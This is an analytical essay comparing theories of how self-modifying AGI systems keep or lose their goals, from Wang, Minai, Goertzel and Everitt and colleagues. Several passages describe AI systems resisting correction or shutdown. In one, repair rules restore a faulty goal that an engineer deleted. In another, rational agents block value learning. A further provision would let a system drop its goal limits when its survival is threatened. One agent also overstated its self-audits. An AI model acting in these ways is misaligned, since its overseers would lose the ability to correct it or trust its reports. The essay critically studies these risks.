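The weakest step in Wang's argument is the claim that remembering the origin of each goal is "very inefficient, if not impossible". The records, at least, would need little storage. A minimal record would identify the parent goal and the belief that linked it to the new one, which takes two 8-byte numbers. A system that derived 1,000 goals a second would produce about 1.4 gigabytes of such records a day, or 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. The disk would eventually fill, but by then most of the early records would be of little use.

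Wang's designs already keep partial records of where conclusions and goals come from. In the 2010 specification, each conclusion has a "stamp" that lists the inputs behind it, so the system doesn't count the same evidence twice. The stamp has a maximum length, and the system ignores whatever doesn't fit. Hahm and colleagues mention in a footnote that NARS keeps a limited record of a derived goal's origins. The 2018 version can also sense which task it derived from which, and use this to answer questions about a conclusion's source.

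Using the records is harder than storing them. If every goal leads to ten others, an original goal has more than a million descendants after six generations, too many for the system to review whenever the original changes. The system could instead look up a goal's ancestors just before it commits to acting on that goal. Even if every goal had three parents, six generations would contain at most 1,092 ancestors, and a computer can check whether they are all still active in well under a second. The system could also reserve the check for actions with serious consequences. In the taxi example, the check would have shown that the system wanted to sell the car only to become rich, and that it was already rich.

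Wang's point about knowledge is much stronger than his point about cost. The firm might need money again, so being rich today doesn't settle whether it should sell cars. If selling cars was always a bad way for a taxi firm to make money, the record would contain an orderly derivation of a mistaken goal. Any system that acts on uncertain beliefs will sometimes derive goals that harm the original ones, however good its records are.

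Wang considers two extremes, in which derived goals are either fully independent of the original ones or provably consistent with them, so the argument does not show that every restriction on alienation destroys intelligence. A system could also derive goals freely and re-examine them before doing anything important. It would sometimes drop a useful goal and have to derive it again, which would waste some time but leave its ability to learn intact. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that designers cannot eliminate goal alienation, but little reason to think that they cannot limit it.

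### Education in place of design

If a system's goals grow out of both its original goals and its experience, its designers need some influence over that experience. Wang calls this education, which he defines in *A General Theory of Intelligence* as planning part of a system's experience to produce certain goals, beliefs and actions. He defends the idea in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Wang says there that a friendly AI will be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He compares asking designers for a safe AI to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals.

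For example, a teacher could tell the taxi system about three firms that sold cars and went broke. The evidence for and against the system's rule would then be equal, so the rule's frequency would fall from 1 to 0.5, and any goal the system derives from it would have an expected desirability of exactly 0.5. The system would no longer have a reason to sell, even though nobody had changed its code or forbidden the sale.

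The timing of the lesson matters. If the system has already derived the goal of selling a car, correcting the rule does not automatically correct the goal, because the system stores the two separately. Beliefs also get harder to shift as evidence accumulates. Three contrary cases are enough to balance three supporting ones, but a rule with 300 supporting cases needs 300 contrary ones. This supports Wang's emphasis on a system's early years, but it also means a bad early lesson may be very hard to correct.

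Wang and colleagues likewise wrote in 2018 that people who need to limit what NARS does in practical use should control its experience rather than build a special version of it. The built-in inference rules and control routines determine only how the system reasons. They contain no values, which is why Wang describes intelligence as morally neutral.

In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang applies the idea to the goals that worry alignment researchers most. He accepts Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will probably derive the goals of protecting themselves and acquiring resources, but replies that people have such goals too, and that the goals become dangerous mainly when pursued at all costs. On this view, teachers should keep these goals from becoming dominant rather than try to prevent them from forming. In NARS, this means giving the system enough other goals, and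 enough knowledge of consequences, to outweigh them. The balance would have to hold in situations no teacher had foreseen, and the commitment rule cannot ensure this because it accounts only for conflicts the system has detected.

Nobody yet knows how to educate such a system. Wang doubts that anyone could prove a theory of AGI education in advance, and expects people to learn most of it by working with "baby AGIs", as parents learn from their children. He therefore rejected Muehlhauser's proposal that researchers should work out how to make AGI safe before working out how to build it.

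Wang says that no one can guarantee the safety of an intelligent system. Designers cannot control everything it experiences, and even a system with good goals may do harm in a new situation through ignorance. He claims only that people can influence what the system becomes. Education may make some goals more likely than others, but it does not firmly limit which goals the system may develop.

### Children also turn out badly

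Readers who commented on the exchange attacked the comparison with children. One wrote that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful, and that a machine would also lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. Another answered that children on average become average people, and few become Genghis Khan. In response, someone asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

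The analogy with raising children is weakest on the consequences of failure. A society can tolerate many failures of upbringing because a bad person is usually no stronger than the neighbours and far weaker than the police. A machine much more capable than the people around it might not face any such check, so a failure rate that is acceptable for children could be disastrous for machines.

The first reader also noticed that Wang's argument supports only half of his position. If nobody can design a safe AGI, that may be a reason not to spend money on trying, but it is no reason to keep building AGI and might well be a reason to slow down. Wang had told Muehlhauser that nobody then had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, but that answer depended on what people knew in 2012 and does not follow from his theory of goals.

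The best reply to the objection came from a commenter, not Wang. Designers can observe and shape a machine's upbringing far more closely than parents can a child's. They can monitor its thoughts, copy the systems that turn out well, and raise them all in a controlled virtual world. NARS suits this approach better than most systems because it stores its beliefs and goals as statements in a formal language. A teacher could look up "sell a car" and read its desire-value before any sale. She could also save a copy before each lesson and restore it if the lesson went wrong, or raise a hundred copies in different ways and keep the best.

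These advantages are real but limited. A word in NARS takes its meaning from the system's own experience, so a teacher who finds a strong goal of avoiding "harm" still has to find out what the system counts as harm. NARS may also handle the same task differently each time, so a copy that behaved well in one trial may behave differently in the next. Close supervision is hard to keep up once the system is at work in the world, and by Wang's own account its goals keep changing there. The reply is therefore strongest for the early years, when the machine is also least dangerous.

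### Minai's bounded alignment

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, came to a similar conclusion by thinking about animals. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he argues that people should expect no more of an AGI agent than of a well-behaved human or a trained animal. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though perhaps not ideal, to almost everyone it affects.

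Minai thinks that perfect alignment is impossible because safety and usefulness conflict. A robot caring for people in a nursing home needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, or it will make bad choices whenever something unexpected happens. The same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. By itself, this shows only that a useful agent can do harm. A skilled surgeon knows many ways to kill a patient, but her training doesn't make her want to. Minai's case depends more on a premise he shares with Wang, that an agent's values may change as it learns, until little of its original good behaviour remains.

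Minai too recommends an early education. Developers of language models usually train a model on huge amounts of data first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values from the beginning, in stages matched to what the agent can understand, until it found violating them mentally intolerable. He admits that even these values may fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people. Experiments on teaching values to language models now provide evidence relevant to his proposal.

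Unlike Wang, he would also consider building in some features that the agent could never change, to limit or expose misalignment before it became dangerous. He does not say what these might be. He calls off-switches counterproductive and futile for independent agents spread across the physical world and the internet.

"Almost always" is a weak standard for the millions or billions of agents that Minai expects. If a million agents each made 100 decisions a day and 99.99% were acceptable, 10,000 decisions a day would still be unacceptable. People could probably live with that if most of the failures were small and could be corrected. But Minai does not promise that people could correct them. He writes that if AGI agents become significantly more intelligent than people, people may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

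## Goertzel's case: let goals change, but control the pace and repair damage

Goertzel agrees with Wang that an intelligent system's goals will not stay as its designers wrote them, but he does not want to leave the outcome mainly to teachers. For years he has looked for something designers could build into a system to keep its goals stable while everything else about it changes. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008), he called the problem "goal drift". A system starts with one top-level goal and repeatedly revises its code, and the side effects of those revisions eventually leave it with a different goal that nobody chose.

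In his early designs, Goertzel tried to keep a system's goals fixed. He now accepts that they will change and tries to limit how fast. His newest work adds a way for a system to recover goals it has lost by accident.

### GOLEM and its fixed parts

Goertzel (2014) presented GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), a design that engineers could wrap around many different AGI systems. He argued informally that such a system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He wanted it to be probably beneficial and almost surely not destructive.

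A blog post from four years earlier, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010), sets out what looks like the same design in an earlier form. Imagine that it runs a city's buses and that its goal is to keep waiting times short. At any moment, an operating program schedules the buses. The system looks for a better one as follows:

1. A searcher proposes candidate programs.
2. A predictor estimates how likely each possible future would be under each candidate.
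3. A goal evaluator, which sits outside the system, scores each of those futures by how well it fulfils the goal.
4. A metaprogram installs the candidate with the best chance of success.

The metaprogram can also replace the searcher and the predictor. A tester rates each new predictor by how well it would have forecast events the system has already recorded. After enough replacements, little of the original system may be left. Only the goal evaluator, the tester and the metaprogram stay as the designers made them. The goal includes preserving this arrangement, so the system has a reason not to tamper with it.

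Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its architecture while it pursued its goal, as long as the goal evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He began a proof but published only the conjecture. The name came from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals.

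Goertzel recognised that his argument depends mainly on the condition that the goal evaluator works correctly. He thought it was probably not very hard to preserve a formally defined goal if some parts of the system were fixed. It would be much harder to build an evaluator that updates the goal when the world changes and still respects its spirit. For example, if the city replaces its buses with small self-driving cars, "short waits at bus stops" no longer captures what the council wanted. Designers could build the evaluator on the same plan as the rest of the system, but then it would need its own evaluator, and so on. The chain has to end with something else, such as a person, a fixed program or a method of combining what many people want.

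Goertzel liked the idea of combining what people want, but noticed that dealing with a superhuman machine would change what they want, so the goals would evolve in directions nobody could foresee. This did not bother him much, provided it happened slowly. In a comment under the post, he wrote that someone who became a god in five seconds would basically be dying, while someone who grew into one over 1,000 years would still be the same person. A machine's goals might therefore need to stay stable only long enough for people to change along with it.

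Goertzel has since abandoned the idea of fixed parts. In 2024 he wrote that making part of a system unchangeable will not work at or above the human level, because the rest of the system will find ways around it. That objection applies to GOLEM's hard-wired tester and metaprogram as well as to AERA's fixed motivations.

### Goals that settle far from where they began

Goertzel (2020) considered a goal that includes its own improvement. The system must achieve some purpose, write a better version of the goal in the same spirit, and then fulfil that version. His example of a purpose was a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. Each version includes the instruction to respect the spirit of the one before, but small errors could still compound until the latest version had little to do with the first.

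Goertzel asked whether such a series of goals might converge, with each version differing less from the last. The series would then approach a goal whose improved version is itself. Ordinary set theory does not allow objects that contain themselves, so he used a variant that does and proposed a way to measure the distance between such objects. He thought it plausible that the series converges under this measure, but did not prove it.

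Goertzel illustrated the idea with the Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle. Each round adds a triangular bump to the middle of every side of the figure, and the bumps are a third the size of those in the previous round. By the hundredth round, nobody could see the difference between one figure and the next, but the first few rounds have already turned the triangle into a different shape.

Goertzel concluded that a system far along the series could be fairly confident that further self-improvement would leave its goals nearly unchanged. But he knew of no reason why self-modification would not cause radical drift in systems with human-like goals, which would probably come first. The result would therefore give the builders of the first system less assurance about its goals than a very advanced system would have about its own.

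### A goal about how goals may change

Goertzel sets out his position most fully in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). A metagoal is a goal about how a system's other goals may change. One kind aims at goal stability, keeping the top-level goals nearly the same while the rest of the system changes. Another aims at moderated goal evolution, which lets the top-level goals keep changing, but only at a modest pace.

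Both kinds rely on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be a rule that turns any point x into another point F(x), and let d(x, y) be the distance between two points. Suppose there is a number c, less than 1, such that for every x and y

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

The theorem states that, in a space without gaps, F leaves exactly one point unchanged, and that applying F repeatedly from any starting point produces a sequence that approaches it. For example, let F be "halve the number and add 3". Starting from 0, it gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and starting from 100, it gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on. Each step halves the difference between the two sequences, and both approach 6, the only number F leaves unchanged.

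The metagoal for goal stability asks for something similar. The system compares its goals at regular intervals and shapes its self-modifications so that

distance from present goals to next goals < c × distance from previous goals to present goals

Suppose the bus system gives short waits a weight of 60% and low costs the other 40%, and in the last period it moved the weight on short waits by 8 points. If c is 0.5, it may move that weight by less than 4 points in the next period, then less than 2, then less than 1. All the changes, including the first 8 points, will add up to less than 16. If c is 0.9, the total could approach 80 points, which is enough to take the weight to 0 or 100%. The metagoal does not limit the size of the first change, which matters as much as c.

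Surprises also keep disturbing a real system's goals, so Goertzel describes the system by a probability distribution over the states it might be in. F turns the distribution for one long period into the distribution for the next. He expects the changes to shrink but not stop. He compares the metagoal to a force that damps a swinging weight while random kicks keep it moving, so the weight ends up trembling slightly instead of coming to rest.

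### The assumption that does the work

A small calculation shows how much this depends on c. Let drift be the distance between a system's present goals and the goals at which it would settle if nothing disturbed it. Suppose c is 0.8, so that after each cycle the drift is at most 0.8 times its previous value, plus 0.1 for new disturbances. A drift of 0.5 can then stay the same from one cycle to the next, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. Drift that starts below 0.5 never exceeds it, and drift that starts above 0.5 falls towards it. In general, this ceiling is the disturbance divided by (1 − c). The table gives the largest drift the rule allows for different values of c, with a starting drift of 1 and a constant disturbance of 0.1.

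| c | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles | After 100 cycles | Ceiling in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | none |
| 1.05 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 393 | none |

If the factor is 1 or more, the rule puts no ceiling on the drift, though the drift might stay small by luck. An engineer watching a few cycles would also struggle to tell a factor of 0.98, which does give a ceiling, from a factor of 1.

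So everything depends on whether self-modification really is contractive, and Goertzel claims only that it is contractive on average. He argues that the metagoal keeps pulling a system's next goals towards its present ones. Since goals largely determine how a system behaves, its behaviour settles as well. Two versions of the system that start in different states should therefore become more alike over time, despite the noise. He says plainly that he only sketches his proofs, and he lists seven ways in which the argument could fail:

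- the system may spend too little effort on the metagoal;
- the environment may push goals apart faster than the metagoal pulls them together;
- rare disasters may outweigh many quiet periods;
- the measure of distance may miss the changes that matter;
- small causes may have sudden large effects;
- the system may have several stable sets of goals and jump between them;
- later self-modifications may wear away the metagoal's influence.

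Even if the argument succeeds, drift can sometimes be far above its average. An average drift of 0.5 is compatible with a drift of 5 or more up to a tenth of the time.

Another gap, not on the list, is that the metagoal compares a system with its own past, whereas the theorem compares two different starting points. For example, one bus system might aim almost entirely for short waits and another for low costs. If each makes smaller and smaller adjustments and settles close to where it began, both satisfy the metagoal, but the distance between them hardly shrinks, so F is not a contraction.

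A designer would be worse off if F were a contraction over the whole space of goals, because the theorem would then lead both systems to the same final pattern, whatever goals they started with. At least one of them would have lost its original goals completely. Goertzel counts the existence of several stable sets of goals as a failure of the argument, but a designer who wants the system to keep the particular goals she chose needs there to be more than one. A local guarantee that goals near the intended ones return to them would serve her better. Goertzel's 2026 work comes closer to this because it measures how far a system has strayed from a particular goal.

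### When the metagoal and the measure may change too

In the simplest version, the system can change anything except the metagoal and the measure of distance. Goertzel thinks fixed parts like these will not last, so he then lets both evolve.

If the metagoal may change, Goertzel requires its changes to shrink by the factor c as well. He thinks this strengthens the case for convergence because it steadies two levels instead of one. This is better than leaving the metagoal unprotected but weaker than keeping it fixed. Only the metagoal itself protects the metagoal, so an early mistake in it weakens the protection against later ones. His inequality keeps c constant. If the system could revise c too, it might raise c from 0.5 by 0.3, then by 0.15, then by 0.075, and so on. Each revision would be half the size of the last, as the rule requires, but c would pass 1 on the way to 1.1 and the ceiling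 on drift would disappear.

Goertzel lets the system change how it measures the distance between goals, because a smarter system will probably find smarter ways to compare them. The system then uses its current measure to judge changes to its goals, its metagoal and the measure itself. He considers this self-reference harmless if the measure is a computer program that can compare programs, including other measures.

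A system can't make a new change look smaller than the last one just by scaling down its measure, because it applies the same measure to both. It could still give less weight to one kind of change. If a revision to the measure has halved the weight of wheelchair access since last month, a change in that goal will count half as much as an equally large change in fares. Changes to the measure must themselves shrink, which limits this loophole, but an early revision might be enough to let an important goal drift.

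To analyse this case, Goertzel imagines a fixed "super-metric" that the system never uses. He suggests that if changes shrink according to the system's evolving measure, they will also shrink according to the fixed one. That holds only if the two measures agree closely enough. Suppose the evolving measure can exaggerate some distances by up to a factor of two compared with others. A change that is 0.8 times the size of the previous one by the evolving measure could then be 1.6 times the size of the previous one by the fixed measure. Goertzel acknowledges that the argument could fail if changes to the measure don't shrink quickly enough.

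### A speed limit for goals

People's goals change, often without regret. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel recalls thinking at 18 that he would never have children because they would distract him from research. He now has five children and a grandchild, and still does research. A metagoal that forbade such changes might leave a system with goals that no longer suit its world.

For moderated goal evolution, Goertzel sets a target for how much a system's goals may vary in a given period. The system estimates the largest variation that could plausibly have occurred in that period, including changes that didn't happen. It then modifies itself so that the gap between this estimate and the target shrinks by a factor c from one period to the next.

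As Goertzel writes it, the rule applies whether goals vary more or less than the target. Suppose the target is 2 points a month and c is 0.5. A bus system whose goals could have varied by 5 points has a gap of 3, which it has to reduce to less than 1.5. A system whose goals could not have varied at all has a gap of 2, and it can reduce that to less than 1, as the rule requires, only by making its goals less settled. Goertzel says moderated goals may also remain steady, so he presumably intends the target as an upper limit. A designer would have to rewrite the rule to count only variation above the target.

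A speed limit also does not determine where the goals end up. At 1 point a month, the weight the bus system gives to short waits could fall from 60% to nothing in five years without breaking the limit. Goertzel accepts this, writing that only the system's way of managing change reaches equilibrium, while its goals "may evolve radically and unpredictably over time". The limit gives people time to notice the direction of change and object, which is useful only if they can still do something about it.

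### What the Schauder-based versions add

Goertzel thinks that improving step by step at a constant rate would be too constraining for very intelligent systems. For them he proposes metagoals based on Juliusz Schauder's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, F has at least one fixed point if it is continuous and maps a compact, convex set into itself, even if it is not a contraction.

He explains what these conditions would mean for an AI system:

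- Continuity means that small changes in goals lead to small changes in how likely the system is to behave in various ways. The bus system either closes a route or keeps it open, but the probability that it closes the route can change gradually.
- Convexity means that a blend of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable, which he expects of a system with many adjustable parts.
- Compactness means that a finite number of template states can represent everything the system might become over some period. Limits on its hardware and energy could ensure this.

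The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but, unlike the contraction theorem, doesn't guarantee that the system will approach it. For example, a quarter turn of a disc meets all the conditions and leaves the centre where it was, but repeating the turn never brings a point on the rim any nearer to the centre.

The system has to search for a point that F barely moves. The basic method divides the space of possibilities into blocks, tests points in each, and keeps dividing the most promising blocks until it finds such a point. This takes an enormous amount of computation, so Goertzel would use a learned model to predict which blocks are worth testing. A self-modifying system might test a point by simulating a modified version of itself and observing the result. The metagoal is to search in this way, to stay within the well-behaved region that the theorem requires, and to change the system's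 goals by no more than a fixed amount k in each period. In a further version, the metagoal and the measure of distance may also change, each with its own cap.

Goertzel expects only "rich-resources minds", with far more computing power than people or early AGI systems, to manage this fully. He also predicts that a system that has to forecast what its modified versions will do will have a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself. It doesn't follow that people would understand it too.

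Goertzel would combine these methods. A system might normally allow moderated change and fall back on goal stability when it is too uncertain or short of computing power. If it has failed badly at its goals for a long time, it should lean towards letting them change, even if it cannot show that the change will be moderate. If it cannot survive or grow under either metagoal, it could set both aside and try "more adventurous self-modification".

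The last provision is worrying because a system that learns of a plan to shut it down might well conclude that it cannot survive under its present rules. It would then be free to drop the limits on its goals just when the people responsible for it most need them. Goertzel says the result resembles the motivations of living creatures and does not offer the simple guarantees some people want.

### Stored, stable and possessed goals

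Limiting deliberate changes does not address forgetting, corrupted memory or other damage. Goertzel took up that problem in a July 2026 post that summarises a longer technical paper with the same main title. He developed the paper in dialogue with Anthropic's Claude and some of his own AI agents, which run on OmegaClaw software. These agents combine a large language model with long-term memory and reasoning built on Hyperon's knowledge graph.

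The post begins with a thought experiment in which someone deletes the sentence that states a system's goal, such as a line in its instructions. A typical language model would stop pursuing the goal, and would pursue the opposite one if instructed to. An honest person doesn't depend on any one sentence in her head to stay honest, because she notices deceptions, finds evasion uncomfortable and remembers how past lies hurt her.

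Goertzel distinguishes three degrees of having a goal. A goal is stored if a statement of it exists somewhere in the system. It is stable if the system cannot drift away from it through deliberate self-modification. The system possesses the goal if its ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair would rebuild the goal after someone deleted it. The rebuilt goal must also control behaviour as the old one did, so restoring the statement alone is not enough.

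Goertzel defines a measure of how far a system is from holding a goal securely, with zero meaning that the goal pervades the system and controls what it does. To possess the goal, the system must keep reducing this distance through its ordinary operation, and damage must increase the distance only in proportion to the amount of damage, so that no small injury sends the system far off course. These are nearly the same conditions as in the metagoals paper, applied to changes that happen to a system instead of changes it chooses. He now prefers this version because he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate deliberate goal change from accidental drift.

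### Why a check on changes needs a repair process

The post reports two results about how this could work in a system that modifies itself, suffers damage and repairs itself all at once. In one, Goertzel concludes that neither the gate, a checkpoint that approves or rejects deliberate self-modifications, nor the "weave", the web of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow, is enough alone. A perfect gate does not stop forgetting or quiet tampering, so without repair the goal erodes at a steady rate. This is the table row with a factor of 1, where small disturbances add up to a drift of 11 after 100 cycles. Without a gate, even a perfect weave can fail all at once, because a single large modification may destroy the memories that repair depends on.

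The other result gives a condition for keeping drift under a ceiling through any number of modifications. Between one change and the next, repair must reduce drift by more than the next round of change and damage will increase it. Otherwise, the goal can disappear after a finite number of steps that each looked harmless. Goertzel therefore wants the gate to check this condition before every change. It should approve a modification when the goal is in good repair and refuse the same modification when the system is still recovering.

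A change therefore only has to be small enough for repair to catch up, whereas the 2024 metagoal required it to bring the system closer to its goals. Suppose repair removes a fifth of the remaining drift every hour and the designers want to keep drift at or below 0.5. If the system changes itself every hour, each change may add at most 0.1. If it waits five hours between changes, each may add 0.34, and if it waits ten hours, 0.45. This rule is more attractive than a ban on large steps, since a designer can allow bigger changes by making the system wait. But it assumes that changes leave the repair process as effective as before, and a self-modifying system might well change the repair process too.

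About a third of the technical paper covers how to build this in Hyperon and OmegaClaw. Each core value gets its own region of the knowledge graph, containing the value, the memories it was learned from and the links through which it affects decisions. Repair rules restore missing parts. If the statement of the value is missing but the memories survive, one rule derives the statement from them again. If the statement is no longer connected to decision-making, another rule reconnects it. The dial counts the missing and disconnected pieces. Engineers can check mechanically whether making the repairs in a different order restores the same value. If it doesn't, Goertzel says, the system never had one definite value.

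This is much more concrete than GOLEM or the metagoals, but less like a person's honesty than the thought experiment suggests. A program that restored a deleted goal from a backup file and reconnected it would seem to pass the same test, even though the goal would not pervade the rest of the program. Testers could delete the backup too, but only if they knew where it was.

Goertzel also brings back some fixed parts. Repair competes for computing power with everything else the system does, so an attacker could destroy a value by depriving the repair process of resources. Goertzel therefore wants a guaranteed minimum for repair, set from above. This does not contradict his expectation that fixed parts will stop working at the human level, as long as his agents remain below it. A more capable system might get around this guarantee too.

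### Regenerative depth, and whether anyone has measured it

The most useful proposal in the post is a way to measure how firmly a system holds a goal. Researchers would copy the system into a sandbox, damage the copy in controlled ways, and record whether the goal returns and how long it takes. They might delete the statement of the goal, erase supporting memories or cut the goal's links to action. Goertzel uses the term regenerative depth for the amount and kinds of damage from which a goal can recover. This proposal could be proved wrong more clearly than most claims about goal stability, because researchers could use the results from some kinds of damage to predict recovery times for others and then check the predictions.

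Goertzel had reported no recovery experiments by August 2026. In July he wrote that experiments "will be done soon", and that a single OmegaClaw agent with one monitored value would supply the first measured regenerative depth. His *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, published in August, describes a plan for groups of OmegaClaw agents to add one new mechanism to themselves at a time and keep it only if it helps. His team was trying preliminary versions of this loop, but the tests for judging the results did not exist yet. The planned tests include a "self lab", in which a simple fixed program decides what the agents may do and the parts that learn cannot make it grant new permissions. Until someone runs the recovery experiments, his statement that OmegaClaw agents can possess goals rests on how the agents are built.

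The agents' own reports would be poor evidence. *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, another 2026 post by Goertzel, describes how an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick audited seven of its beliefs about itself and found nothing wrong. When a colleague then challenged the beliefs, five turned out to be inflated. The agent's account of this is inconsistent, since in one message it says the colleague caught two. The agent sensibly argued that it needed audits on a fixed schedule because it could not be relied on to notice when it needed one. It later wrote code for such audits but described the scheduling part as "validated but dormant", so they were not yet part of its normal operation.

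A measure that counts missing memories and broken links doesn't rely on the system's own opinion. But it counts only what the designers thought to include, and every decision to approve a change would depend on it.

### A bad goal can be just as persistent

The definition of possession does not depend on what the goal is. A bus system could possess the goal of hiding accidents from the council, with memories that support the goal and repair rules that restore it, and might score very well on regenerative depth. Goertzel himself lists whether persistence is the same as goodness "or just stubbornness" among the questions a serious ethics of self-modification has to answer, but the post does not answer it.

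Goertzel's earlier work offers a partial reply to the objection that regenerative depth also protects bad goals. In 2010, he divided the problem of building a predictably beneficial AGI into two parts: giving the system a beneficial goal, and making sure that it keeps whatever goal it has. Regenerative depth addresses only the second part, so on this view, protecting bad goals is not a fault in the theory. That is fair, but the two parts affect each other, because the better a system keeps its goal, the more harm results from giving it the wrong one.

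A reader who commented on Goertzel's post made the objection more precise. The dial registers only that a system has moved away from a goal, not whether the movement is damage or a justified correction. The gate doesn't distinguish them either, since it only compares the size of a disruption with the capacity for repair. A system with a deeply possessed value could therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal.

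Suppose the council discovers that the bus system keeps waits short by skipping stops where wheelchair users are waiting. An engineer deletes the faulty goal and writes a better one. The deletion triggers the repair rules, which derive the old goal again from the memories behind it, which are still intact. The dial then shows that the system has recovered. The goal-protecting agents that Omohundro and Bostrom described need foresight to resist such a correction, but this system undoes it through ordinary maintenance.

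Goertzel would let goals change, but he objects to accidental, unsupervised or thoughtless change. Whenever engineers change something a value depends on, he would have them supply a map from the old structure to the new one, as database engineers do. An engineer could use the same explicit structure to find and remove all of a faulty goal's supporting memories and repair rules, and could also cut off the resources guaranteed for repair. But an attacker would do the same things, and the guarantee exists to stop him. To accept the engineer's correction and resist the attack, the system would need a way to identify who has the authority to change its goals, which the dial does not measure.

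## Do goals hold while the rest of the system changes?

Wang's 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser contains the plainest statement of the disagreement about goals. They agreed that experience changes the goals a system adopts as means to other ends. Muehlhauser expected final goals to last, because he accepted Bostrom's argument that a capable agent has a reason to protect them. He thought this made such a machine partly predictable. If it has plenty of knowledge and resources, people who know its final goals can be fairly confident that its next action will serve them, even if they cannot say what the action will be. For example, he thought a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through the video game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes would very probably succeed.

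Before Muehlhauser made his prediction, Wang had told him that the goals an adaptive system actively pursues change constantly with its experience, and that nobody should assume the initial goals will always dominate. The day after the prediction, Wang suggested ending the discussion because trying to convince each other would be a poor use of their time.

Unlike NARS, Muehlhauser's agent has one standard for comparing whole futures, and it judges a change to its goals by that standard, as it would any other event. NARS decides by whichever goals are active. Its measure of what is desirable, the imaginary statement D, only sums up those goals, so it shifts when they do. An old goal can count against its own displacement only while it is still strong enough to compete.

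Muehlhauser argued that his definition of AGI covered both machines because both use resources efficiently to achieve goals. That may be fine as a definition, but a system can achieve goals well without checking every change against a final goal.

Experiments could distinguish Muehlhauser's kind of agent from Wang's. Engineers could give two copies of the taxi firm's system the same goals and run them in very different cities for a year. Copies of Muehlhauser's agent would learn different methods for achieving the same goals, while copies of Wang's would also develop different goals. The engineers could then offer each copy a change that would help with today's bookings but weaken one of its original goals. Muehlhauser's agent would reject the change, while Wang's would accept it unless an active goal opposed it. Extra computing power should also make the goals of Muehlhauser's agent more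 stable, but it might not do so for Wang's, which could use the power to derive more goals.

### When an agent keeps its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an agent would behave as Muehlhauser expected. They presented a shorter version at the AGI conference where Steunebrink and colleagues introduced EXPAI.

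In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent picks an ordinary action at every step, along with the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. If it picks the one it already has, it has not modified itself. They let the agent make practically any modification at any time, which is more than a real system could do, because they wanted to know whether an agent with that much freedom would misuse it.

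Consider their example of an agent that plays chess for a reward. It discovers that it can replace its goal of winning with a goal that every situation satisfies completely. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Which goal judges the future | How it expects to act after a change | What it does with the chance to modify itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have by then | does not matter | makes itself easy to satisfy |
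| Ignorant | its present goal | just as it acts now | may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present goal | as the changed version would act | makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent swaps its goal at once, because the new goal gives the highest possible score whatever happens on the board. In the worst case, its only aim is then to survive and keep receiving that score, and it may be hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to swapping. It predicts its own future moves as if nothing inside it could change, so it rates every modification as equally good.

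Only the realistic agent sees the problem. It evaluates each choice roughly as follows, using its present utility function throughout:

value of a choice = expected utility at the next step + γ × value of what the next version will do

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. If the agent changed its goal so that any position satisfied it, it would no longer have a reason to win. Its present goal rates that outcome as worse, so the agent does not make the change.

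Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts by choosing optimally, then at every later step the current version's actions are as good, by the original utility function, as those the original version would have chosen. The proof is by contradiction. A worse successor would lower the value of the choice that installed it, so an optimal agent would not have made that choice. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result of this kind for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their agent can break ties in any way and will still make only harmless changes.

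Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will also resist correction if its makers specified its goal wrongly. They add that if a realistic agent is supposed to learn its values gradually, it will want to modify itself to stop learning, because its present values give it no reason to let a teacher change them. Steunebrink hoped that an EXPAI system's values would become stable after a good upbringing, but a realistic agent would try to stabilise them at the start of that upbringing.

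### What imperfect agents may lose

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action and knows how each modification would affect it. Under AIKR, an agent lacks the resources for the first and the knowledge for the second.

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens to the theorem when an agent lacks each kind of perfection, and found that the two imperfections have very different effects.

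Take an agent that can earn up to 1 unit of utility per step and has a γ of 0.99, so that the best possible future is worth 100. Suppose it knows everything it needs to know but chooses slightly badly, giving up at most 0.01 of that 100 when it starts. If it can modify itself, the most it may be losing by step t is

0.01 / 0.99^(t − 1)

up to the maximum of 100. After 100 steps this is 0.027, which hardly matters. After 500 steps it is 1.5, and after about 920 it reaches 100, which means that the agent's behaviour may have become as bad as possible.

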